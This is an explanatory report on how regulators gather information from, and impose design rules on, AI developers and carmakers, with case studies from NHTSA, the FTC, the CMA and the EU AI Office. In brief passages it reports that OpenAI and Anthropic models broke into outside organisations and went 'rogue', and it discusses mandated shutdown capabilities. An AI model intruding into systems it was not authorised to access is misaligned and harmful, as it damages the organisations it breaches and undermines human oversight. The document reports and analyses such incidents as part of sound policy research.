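# Information-Gathering Powers and Design Mandates in the Oversight of AI Developers

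## What information powers and design mandates are

Governments can use two kinds of legal tool to oversee companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An information-gathering power is legal authority to make a company provide documents, data, answers, testimony or access. A design mandate is a binding rule that requires or forbids a given feature or way of working in a product. Regulators of cars, drugs and chemicals used both long before AI. Legislators in the United States and the European Union are now adapting them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

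An AI developer knows far more about its model than any official does, and both tools respond to this problem. The developer has the results of its own safety tests, records of incidents and near misses, and plans for models still in training, and it knows where its safeguards have failed. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this an information deficit between industry and government. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so the complaint does not come only from industry's critics. They note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots.

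The developer also has reasons to be selective about what it reveals, since a regulator who learns of a hazard may impose a costly rule. Economists call such a gap in knowledge an information asymmetry, and the problem long predates AI. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how US agencies get information from industry, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) recall that tobacco companies knew the dangers of cigarettes decades before government did. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, its chemists tested cigarettes almost round the clock for signs of added nicotine and found nothing useful. The agency learned much more from patent applications in which the companies boasted of methods for controlling nicotine levels.

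### Two approaches and their neighbours

Car regulation offers a simple example of each approach. The US vehicle-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives them five days to report the most serious ones, but doesn't require any change to the car. A rule that every new car must have seat belts is a design mandate, which the maker can meet without telling the agency anything else it knows.

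President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of very large models to give the federal government the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would impose a design mandate by requiring a shutdown function. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

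Performance standards and process rules are easy to confuse with design mandates. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the means to the maker. For example, it might require a car to stop from a given speed within a given distance, but let the engineers choose the brakes. A process rule governs the company instead of the product, for instance by requiring it to have a system for finding and managing risks. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two state laws that illustrate the difference between a design mandate and a process rule. California's AI Transparency Act imposes a design mandate because it requires developers of generative models to build in digital watermarking, which marks output as machine-made. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, set process rules that required risk-management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk systems.

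The type of rule affects competition as well as safety. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a rule naming a technology can favour the firm that already uses it, where a performance standard might not. The type of rule also changes what the regulator has to know, but even a performance standard requires someone to decide which result is feasible and how to measure it. NHTSA could write a meaningful standard for tyres in the 1970s only after one manufacturer, Uniroyal, broke with the industry and submitted its own proposal. A process rule requires the least technical knowledge from officials but also guarantees the least, because a company can run an exemplary risk programme and still release a dangerous product.

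The boundary between the categories is not always clear. The House bill, for example, would require a capability to stop a model from running, cut off its users' access and shut it down. It would not prescribe the mechanism, so it mandates a feature but leaves most of the engineering open.

Many laws combine information powers with design mandates. The same bill would add incident reports within 15 days, subpoenas, sworn testimony and on-site inspection. The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required both a full-shutdown capability and a written safety protocol. California's later statute, SB 53, has no shutdown clause. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists its main parts as safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protection,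 which are a mix of information duties and process rules. Compromise in the United States usually moves in this direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, reports that the state measures that passed were the modest ones that mirror what companies already do.

### Information powers from weakest to strongest

Information powers differ a good deal in force. The table ranks five of them by how little they leave to the company's choice.

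| Power | Who starts it | What the company hands over | Who sees it | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Either side, by agreement | Whatever the two agree on: a model to test, papers, a site visit | The officials whom the company admits | No legal penalty, but perhaps closer scrutiny |
| Routine reporting | A legislature or agency, once, for a whole group of companies | Set facts, at set dates or after set events | The agency, and often the public in part | Fines, often by the day |
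| Targeted order | The agency, by naming a company | Answers and documents on the agency's questions | The agency, which usually keeps trade secrets confidential | Fines or a court order |
| Testimony under oath | The agency, by subpoena | A person's answers, including to follow-up questions | Investigators, and the public if a hearing or trial follows | Court enforcement, and prosecution for lying |
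| Inspection | The agency, by a visit or its own tests | Access to premises, records or the product itself | Inspectors, who choose where to look | Fines, a search warrant or loss of market access |

Voluntary access is common in AI. Many companies have agreed to preview and share models with US agencies, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the House bill. How voluntary such arrangements are depends on the threat companies face if they refuse. The FDA had no authority to inspect cigarette factories, yet the head of Philip Morris let a team of its officials, none of whom had been inside a tobacco plant before, tour one, most likely in the hope of heading off regulation. Companies are less willing to cooperate when the threat is weaker. After the attacks of September 2001, the Environmental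 Protection Agency (EPA) asked several dozen chemical plants to accept security visits, and only a few cooperated. Those that agree are also unlikely to be typical.

Routine reporting removes that bias because careless companies must file too. NHTSA's crash order is in effect a routine reporting requirement, although the agency serves it on companies by name. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items on the form, so the rest of a report can become public. Penalties for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series. Routine reports cover only what the company itself has noticed, and only the categories that officials thought of when they wrote the form.

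A targeted order lets the agency investigate a specific matter. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations. The Office sent formal requests because it found the papers the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. If it does, the Commission can fine a provider that evades a request up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI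 models, block market access*, 2026).

Sworn testimony, unlike a written answer, gives investigators a person they can question further and prosecute for lying. The US Federal Trade Commission has statutory power to compel such testimony, but many agencies do not. The FDA, for example, lacked a general subpoena power throughout its tobacco inquiry. Even an agency with the power may not get a quick answer, because a company can contest a subpoena through several stages of administrative and judicial review.

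Of the information-gathering powers, inspection depends least on the company's own account. Kolt and colleagues observe that aviation regulators may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and argue that officials without comparable information about frontier AI cannot assess its risks for themselves. The gap has narrowed in the EU, where the Commission has had the power to evaluate models directly since August 2026. How well it can use that power depends partly on its staff. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that even plain disclosure works only if an agency has the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information, and inspectors need at least as much expertise.

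### Why firms stay silent, and how regulators get them to talk

The table ranks legal force. Coglianese and colleagues give reasons to doubt that force is what brings in the most useful knowledge.

One model treats disclosure as a game among the firms in an industry. Suppose two firms hold the same damaging fact. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If both reveal it, each gets 6. If only one reveals it, that firm gets 8 and the silent one gets 0. A firm that expects the other to stay silent does best by staying silent too, because it gets 10 instead of 8. If both firms expect silence, the regulator doesn't learn the fact from either of them.

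Now suppose firm B gains from disclosure, perhaps because it already has a safer process and a new rule would hurt its rival more. In this illustrative example, B does better by revealing, whether or not A does. Its payoff is 11 instead of 10 if A stays silent, and 6 instead of 0 if A reveals. A can foresee this and reveals too, since it then gets 4 instead of 0. Both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. Suspicion alone can lead to the same result, because a firm that fears its rival has B's payoffs will also want to reveal.

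The regulator therefore has two strategies. One is to find a firm like B. In the 1970s makers of aerosol sprays jointly opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellants that damage the ozone layer, until S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier, and its announcement showed that a ban was feasible. Employees can also disclose information that their firm withholds. The other strategy is to change firms' incentives by penalising silence or rewarding candour. Kolt and colleagues propose such a reward for AI, under which only developers that contribute safety information would receive what the others contribute.

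Companies that cooperate with regulators can face retaliation from competitors. A former executive of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that after it cooperated, competitors tried to hold up some of its new construction. The researchers think both strategies work best through informal, less visible contact because companies fear such retaliation.

Agencies have six ways to get information, by one count. They can make a licence or other decision conditional on disclosure, compel reports and access, reward disclosure, ask without compulsion, hold formal hearings and consultations, or talk informally. The White House budget office estimated in 2003 that 39.7% of authorised federal information requests were conditions of some benefit, 38.4% were mandatory and 21.9% were voluntary. Making approval conditional on disclosure can fail, as when the drug company Eli Lilly won approval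 for Oraflex without disclosing deaths overseas. The drug later reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States.

Compulsion has three weaknesses of its own. First, it is politically unpopular, and Congress requires agencies to get the budget office's approval before they put identical questions to about ten or more companies. Second, the agency must already know enough to ask the right question, because firms rarely volunteer more than they are asked for. Third, officials can seldom tell whether an answer is complete. When the EPA offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had failed to hand over studies of toxic substances, they produced 11,000 of them, although the law already allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. Some companies blamed ambiguous rules, and the total does not show how many of the studies mattered, but it does suggest that a legal duty to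 report is not enough to make companies comply.

Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators should generally look for a willing source first, and compel disclosure when no such source is likely, when the matter is urgent or when they want to confirm something they already know. The case for asking informally rests on theory, interviews and individual episodes, with no measured comparison of what each approach yields. In one study they cite, of sixteen proposed rules that agencies changed before adopting them, public comments had supplied influential new facts for only one, while informal political processes accounted for changes to fourteen. That may mean that officials learn more in private, but it may equally mean that firms lobby more effectively there, which would count against the informal approach.

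### Three tests

Track record, exposure to capture and speed are the tests by which to compare these instruments.

An instrument's track record means what changed in the world after an agency used it, such as a recall, a safer product, or a harm that did not recur. Collecting documents does not count by itself. For example, the FDA's tobacco investigators learned a great deal about how companies controlled nicotine, but in 2000 the Supreme Court held that the agency had no jurisdiction over tobacco products.

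Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates. If politicians cause the shift, it is called political capture. Private contact with officials encourages companies to speak more freely, but it also gives them their best chance to influence those officials. Coglianese and colleagues accept this risk and want administrative law to balance openness against secrecy.

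Speed includes both how long an instrument takes to produce an answer or a rule and how long that answer or rule stays current. It is one reason people are interested in supervision, in which officials watch named companies continuously and can both question them and require changes. The speed of information powers depends heavily on whether the legislature has already acted. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, but those powers took effect two years after the AI Act came into force.

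## Vehicle-safety orders and crash reporting

In 2021, NHTSA used a power it already had under the vehicle-safety statute to require crash data from companies developing automated driving. Under 49 U.S.C. 30166, the agency can demand reports or answers from any person "by general or special order", and under oath if it chooses. NHTSA still cites that power for its crash-reporting order. "Any person" includes parts suppliers and software firms as well as carmakers. The agency uses a special order to question a named company, usually about a suspected defect, and a general order to impose the same duty on many companies at once.

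### From questions to a recall

Under 49 CFR 510.7, NHTSA can use a special order to ask a company about its organisation, conduct and management as well as its products. The agency can also set the form of the answers and a reasonable deadline. Officials can therefore ask who knew about a fault, when they learned of it and what they did next. When NHTSA questioned General Motors (GM) in 2014, it allowed thirty days and required answers under oath.

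The company may claim that parts of its answer are trade secrets. It marks the passages, justifies the claim in writing, certifies it and supplies a second copy without them. If NHTSA's chief counsel accepts the claim, the agency withholds the passages from the public, but its investigators still have them.

If the company misses the deadline or answers only in part, NHTSA can seek a civil penalty for each day of delay. It can also ask the Justice Department to sue for the answers, and a court may then have to decide whether the demand was lawful. In 2014 the maximum penalty was $7,000 a day, capped at $35 million for a related series of violations. Congress tripled both figures at the end of 2015, and inflation adjustments have since raised them further.

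NHTSA investigators must then compare the company's answers with complaints, warranty claims and their own tests. If they conclude that there is a defect, they ask the company for a recall. Most companies agree at that point or earlier. If one refuses, NHTSA must issue an initial decision, hold a public meeting at which the company can argue its case, and make a final decision before it can order a recall. The company can then challenge the order in court. The whole process can be very slow. NHTSA opened an investigation of airbag inflators made by ARC Automotive in July 2015 and reached its initial decision in September 2023, after ARC had refused a recall.

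NHTSA can also use special orders to find out whether a company reported a safety defect on time. A company must notify the agency within five working days of determining that its product has a safety defect, and its sworn answers about who knew what can show that it missed this deadline. Exposing late reporting was a large part of what the orders achieved in the two best-known cases.

### GM's ignition switch and Takata's airbags

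The ignition switch in several small GM models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled and the airbags lost power. GM began a recall in February 2014, and on 4 March NHTSA sent it a special order with 107 questions. By the 3 April deadline, more than a third of them still lacked full answers. GM said that an outside lawyer's internal investigation had to finish first. NHTSA's chief counsel replied that some of the questions were basic and that GM must already have the answers, and began fining GM $7,000 a day.

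GM settled in May 2014. It paid the daily fines and a further $35 million, then the legal maximum, admitted that it had failed to report the defect on time, and accepted closer supervision of its safety decisions. Its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM's revenue the previous year was about $155 billion, so the maximum penalty equaled about two hours' sales, and fines of $7,000 a day gave the company little reason to hurry.

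The recall had already begun when NHTSA issued the order, so the order didn't uncover the defect. A private lawsuit did much to uncover it. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, hired an engineer who compared switches from older and newer cars. He found that the part had been changed without a new part number. NHTSA's questions came later and helped establish how long GM had delayed.

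Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA sent it two special orders, in October and November 2014. In February 2015 the agency complained that Takata had delivered about 2.4 million pages without explaining what they contained, and began to fine it $14,000 a day, or $7,000 for each order. Takata disputed that it was failing to cooperate. Sending documents in bulk without explanation can obstruct an investigation about as much as withholding them, because the agency has to find the answer itself.

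In May 2015, under this pressure, Takata declared inflators in about 34 million US vehicles defective, and NHTSA suspended the daily fine. In a settlement that November, Takata agreed to pay $70 million, with up to $130 million more if it broke the terms or further violations emerged. It also admitted that it had known of a defect without reporting it in time and had given the agency selective, incomplete or inaccurate information. That conduct went back at least to 2009, when NHTSA looked into earlier recalls of Takata airbags. The agency closed that inquiry after about six months.

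The orders gave NHTSA leverage over Takata and evidence of concealment, but even full answers might not have explained why the inflators exploded. Independent laboratories tested the inflators and determined that they exploded because moisture and repeated temperature changes had degraded the ammonium nitrate propellant over several years.

### What NHTSA already had

NHTSA had held some of the evidence about GM for years, according to a June 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*. In 2007 GM gave the agency a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash, in which the trooper named the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had not opened. NHTSA staff reviewed the report but missed the connection. That same year, the agency considered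 formally investigating airbag failures in these cars but decided against it.

The auditors traced this to ordinary weaknesses in how the defects office handled information. One employee first screened the hundreds of public complaints that arrived each working day and set aside about nine in ten. Carmakers chose the categories under which they filed their regular early-warning reports, and NHTSA did little to check their choices. Some of the staff who interpreted statistical tests had no training in statistics. NHTSA accepted the inspector general's seventeen recommendations, but progress was uneven. In a 2023 audit, the inspector general found that NHTSA was still missing its own deadlines for defect investigations.

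Companies also failed to file what the law required. In late 2014, in response to another special order, Honda admitted leaving 1,729 death and injury claims out of its early-warning reports over eleven years. NHTSA fined it $70 million. The special order worked well because the agency already suspected under-reporting and could ask about it directly. In the GM case, however, NHTSA lacked staff who could recognise the important page among those it already had, and an agency with that problem gains little from the power to demand more documents.

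### The Standing General Order

NHTSA uses special orders to investigate faults it already suspects, but it issued the Standing General Order to learn of crashes as they happened. It served the first version on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, including carmakers and robotics, ride-hailing and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). In May 2026, the list of companies had 106 names. Companies that aren't on the list don't have to report, so NHTSA has to notice newcomers and add them.

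The older early-warning system was too slow and vague for this purpose. Its reports arrive only once a quarter and do not identify cars with automated features, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Manufacturers have to include a death only if someone has already alleged a defect.

The order covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all of the driving, at least under certain conditions. The requirements are stricter for automated driving because there may be no human driver to step in.

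A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Without such a margin, a company could leave out a crash in which the software disengaged and returned control a moment before the collision. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) justifies the 30 seconds as allowing for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. An attempt to switch the system on counts too, even if the car rejects it. A crash also counts if the car touched nothing but its sudden stop allegedly made two other vehicles collide.

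The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required companies to report serious crashes to NHTSA within one day of receiving notice. The order defines notice broadly, so a news article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts even if the company has verified nothing. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, relaxed the one-day deadline and several other terms.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
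|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days, with an update the next month if important facts change |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days for both technologies | Five days for automated driving, no duty for Level 2 |
| Other crashes with automated driving | All, by the 15th of the next month | By the same date, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |
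| Month without a crash | A report saying so | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | A report from each | One report, unless another company has materially different facts |

NHTSA explained that it extended the deadline because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends and on holidays, yet the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted officials directly after a particularly serious crash. Requiring a report within a day therefore gained little when the agency was not ready to act on it.

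Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recalls speculation that the Trump administration would repeal the order, but calls the amendment "slightly deregulatory". The change for towed Level 2 cars probably has the clearest drawback. Makers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash that wrecks a car but doesn't open an airbag or send anyone to hospital.

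The order is still temporary. NHTSA renewed it for three years in April 2025, so it runs until April 2028 unless the agency replaces it. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* gives an expiry date of April 2026, which fits the previous version. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the terms unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve the paperwork for another three years. NHTSA had a permanent rule on its agenda in 2025, as Sidley noted, but a year later it was still planning the rule and had not published a proposal for comment.

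### What the reports have led to

NHTSA's first public release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving automated driving systems. The agency now expects 9,574 submissions a year: 3,704 first reports on Level 2 crashes, 5,425 on automated driving crashes and 445 updates. NHTSA states that the Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, but it gives no number and does not list the recalls that followed.

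In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, covering about 2.4 million cars, after it identified four reports under its crash-reporting order of crashes in fog, sun glare or similar conditions. One of the crashes had killed a pedestrian. The order probably revealed a pattern that would have been easy to miss in police records, because the crashes happened in different places and police seldom record whether such software was on.

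Other recalls are less closely tied to reports under the order. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo in May 2024, relying partly on those reports and partly on other accounts of odd driving. Waymo recalled its software twice before NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025, once after a car hit a utility pole and once over collisions with gates and chains. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings meant to keep Autopilot drivers attentive, after an investigation that started with crashes from before the order existed. Crashes continued after the recall, so NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the new warnings worked.

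In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device that owners add to their cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that cars using its software had run into stopped vehicles, killing three people and injuring another 11. The order names comma.ai, so the company had to report such crashes once it knew of them, but that doesn't establish that its reports prompted the investigation.

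### Incomplete and late reports

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

That was the most important fact for a safety investigator, because the software had misjudged what it had hit and chosen a dangerous manoeuvre. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and agreed to extra reporting. In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000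 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

The fines were minor compared with the loss of Cruise's permits, which came from the state rather than NHTSA. The case also depended on Cruise's video of the whole event, which officials could compare with the written account on the form. Regulators have not seen video of most reported crashes.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes, although most were subject to the one-day or five-day deadlines. Tesla told the agency that the delays were due to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to check the cause and extent of the delays and whether any reports were still missing.

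Outside checks on crash reports are limited. Some commenters in 2026 wanted independent verification of every report. NHTSA refused, saying that this would delay the first warning and that it compares reports with police records, press coverage and consumer complaints. Those comparisons should catch a well-publicised crash, but they are less likely to catch one in which only the car's own data show that the software was on.

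### Why the counts are not crash rates

In the June 2022 release Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 Level 2 crashes and Honda for 90. It is tempting to conclude that Tesla's system was the more dangerous of the two, but the figures cannot support that. The number of reports from a company depends on three things:

reports = miles driven with the system on × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about

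The public sees only the number of crash reports, which depends on how many miles a company's cars drive, how often they crash per mile, and what share of those crashes the company learns about. A company with a more dangerous system can therefore file fewer reports. Suppose company A's cars drive 50 million miles, crash twice per million miles, and automatically notify the company of every crash. A files 100 reports. Company B's cars drive 10 million miles and crash ten times per million miles, so they also have 100 crashes, but B learns of only a fifth of them and files 20 reports.

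Outsiders can't easily estimate how far a company's vehicles travel or what share of their crashes the company learns about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have made or operate, or how far those vehicles travel. Robotaxi fleets record nearly everything, but many makers of privately owned Level 2 cars learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

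Even Tesla, which collects more data than most carmakers, misses many crashes. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had fired. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. Crashes with airbag deployment are the more serious ones, so Tesla probably misses far fewer than 82% of reportable Level 2 crashes, but nobody outside the company can say how many it misses.

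Other errors affect the totals. Companies have sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving, or the reverse, and one crash can appear more than once if officials cannot match the reports. The narrower reporting criteria of June 2025 also make it hard to compare counts before and after that date, since the count could fall without any improvement in safety.

Many of the public files also lack the company's narrative of the crash. A company may claim confidentiality only for this narrative, the software version, and whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for. Tesla has routinely withheld its narratives. Without them, an outside researcher cannot tell whether a car drove into a barrier or was hit from behind by another driver. NHTSA can read the full text, so redaction limits public scrutiny more than it limits the agency.

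A company can fill some of these gaps voluntarily. Waymo publishes its mileage, and its researchers have compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. The resulting crash rate depends on the company's own mileage figure.

Honigman reported that an early plan for NHTSA's permanent rule included the missing numbers, fleet sizes and miles travelled. In 2026 the agency declined to add mileage to the present order, arguing that the order is an early-warning device that was never meant to rank companies, and that investigators can request mileage when they need it. This is reasonable for finding defects, since a few similar crashes may justify an investigation whatever the crash rate. It is less helpful to a legislator who wants to know whether automated cars are safer than human drivers.

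### Burden and the case for keeping the order

Companies have mainly complained about the burden of reporting. They told NHTSA that the one-day deadline was unnecessarily onerous, brought no real benefit and made inaccurate reports more likely. In 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked for a reporting deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, and questioned the agency's estimates of the work involved. One commenter wanted to drop Level 2 systems from the reporting requirement altogether.

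NHTSA's estimates of the reporting burden are fairly low. The agency assumes that each report takes two hours of work, split among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. That comes to 19,208 hours a year for all companies, down from 31,319 under the previous version, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. The average is roughly $250 a report, or $22,000 a company, though a few large fleets bear much more. A complicated crash surely takes longer than two hours to report, but even at several times the estimate, the cost would be small for an industry that sells millions of cars. NHTSA's case is weaker on the benefits, for which it offers no comparable figure.

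The agency rejected the request to count deadlines in business days and kept Level 2 systems in the order. It also rejected requests to collect more data, including reports of near misses, because this would add to the reporting burden. Near misses could reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, so leaving them out limits how early the agency can learn of one.

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, supports the order but thinks it is too weak. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the group's January 2026 survey, in which 89% of Americans said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving self-driving vehicles. The survey is good evidence of public support, but it doesn't show whether the reports prevent crashes. The group also wants to make companies publish nearly all crash narratives, because the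 crashes happen on public roads.

Consumer Reports' most important criticism is that the reporting deadline does not begin until a company learns of a crash. Ford collected data from cars with BlueCruise to evaluate the system, but had not designed the programme to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal crash investigators called. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to receive crash data to be required to identify and report crashes.

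NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that notice can come from any source, but this doesn't oblige a company to look for crashes. A carmaker that builds good crash detection files more reports, attracts more attention from investigators and looks worse in the public totals than a competitor that waits for others to report crashes to it.

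## Market studies and special reports by competition and consumer authorities

Unlike NHTSA, which can question only companies connected with vehicles, competition and consumer authorities can question companies in almost any industry. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could therefore examine AI companies without waiting for an AI law. Both can study a whole market before they suspect anyone of an offence. After a study, the FTC has to start a separate case or rulemaking to make companies change, whereas the CMA can issue a binding order after an inquiry. The CMA used that power to make Britain's largest banks build a data interface.

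### How a 6(b) order works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act of 1914 lets the FTC order companies to file special reports, meaning written answers to its questions. The power covers wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, as the FTC noted when it sent such orders to chatbot companies in September 2025. The commissioners pass a resolution that defines the subject and authorises compulsory orders, then vote to issue the orders. They voted 3–0 to issue the chatbot orders, with no Democrats left on the commission. Those orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

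The study covered AI companions, which are programs that imitate human conversation to offer emotional support, advice or entertainment, and focused on their effects on children and teenagers. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* has 23 numbered questions, most with several parts. The FTC asked for statistics that only the company could have, such as monthly revenue for each age group and the 95th percentile of minutes per chat session. It also asked for design material, including the system prompts (standing instructions to the model) behind the 25 characters most popular with each age group.

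The more revealing questions concern what a company knew and what it decided not to do. Each company must list the safety measures it considered, before and after launch, and explain why it rejected any of them. It must also hand over documents about concerns its employees raised, and explain how it decided whether to allow sexual conversations, including with minors. Such broad questions make it harder for a company to withhold information because nobody asked for it, but they also make it easier to overwhelm the agency with documents, as Takata did to NHTSA.

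Companies had 45 days to answer. Within the first 14, each had to tell FTC staff which questions it could not fully answer and who held the missing information. A company official had to swear to the finished report and explain any remaining gaps. In practice the 45-day deadline was negotiable, because companies could ask staff to narrow the questions. The order also covered data up to the date of "full and complete compliance", so the FTC evidently expected some answers to come late.

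The penalty for lateness was about $700 a day in 2025, a small fraction of the maximum under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, and it starts only 30 days after the FTC notifies a company that it is in default. A court order is the more serious threat, since a company that defies one is in contempt.

The FTC publishes confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and gives a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company has marked confidential. These terms probably make companies more candid, but they also weaken a study's public effect. 6(b) reports often describe what "some" companies do without identifying them, whereas NHTSA's crash data name the manufacturer.

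Seven is a typical number of recipients. The FTC usually sends nine orders or fewer because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires it to publish its plan for comment and get budget office approval before sending ten or more, and clearance commonly takes at least six months. Studies this small can miss much of an industry. The chatbot orders, for example, did not go to Luka, which makes the early companion app Replika.

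### What the FTC's studies have led to

The FTC accepted the delay for a study of generic drugs, which became one of the clearest cases of a 6(b) study changing the law. It announced the plan in October 2000, obtained clearance in April 2001 and sent orders to nearly 80 companies. At the time, a brand-name drug maker could automatically hold up a generic competitor's approval for 30 months by suing it over a patent. The companies' answers showed that some brand-name makers had listed further patents to obtain additional delays, which added between 4 and 40 months for eight drugs.

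In its July 2002 report, the FTC recommended limiting each generic drug application to one automatic delay. Congress largely adopted the recommendation in December 2003. The study addressed a narrow question that could be answered by counting, and Congress received it while members were already working on drug legislation.

The social media study was much broader and slower. The FTC sent orders to nine companies in December 2020, among them Facebook, YouTube and TikTok's owner ByteDance, and published its report in September 2024. The report mostly described practices from 2019 and 2020. It found that companies collected more data than users would expect, that some kept the data indefinitely, and that many treated teenagers much like adults. The FTC recommended a federal privacy law, but Congress had not passed one a year later. The agency tightened its own rules on children's data in January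 2025, but it had begun reviewing them in 2019, before the study.

In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI for its study of the cloud companies' investments in AI developers. It published the staff report just under a year later, on 17 January 2025 (FTC, 2025). Staff had read contracts that outsiders could not see, and they described terms that committed developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The report identified possible harms to competition but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The agency's leadership changed three days after publication, and no case or rule is known to have followed from the study.

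The FTC does not seem to have published its chatbot report. The page for its *6(b) Orders to File Special Report* showed no report in late August 2026, more than eleven months after the agency issued the orders, and there is no sign of one since.

Companies and legislators acted sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls later in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Character Technologies announced the same month that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, citing regulators' questions among its reasons. The FTC's orders may have added to the pressure, but bereaved parents were already suing both companies, so little of the change can be credited to the study.

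### Market studies and investigations in the UK

The CMA has a stricter timetable and stronger powers. Once it publishes a formal market study notice, it has twelve months to report and can demand documents, data, forecasts and evidence from witnesses. Since January 2025 it has been able to fine a company that withholds information up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay. For Alphabet, whose 2024 revenue was about $350 billion, the 1% fine alone could reach about $3.5 billion.

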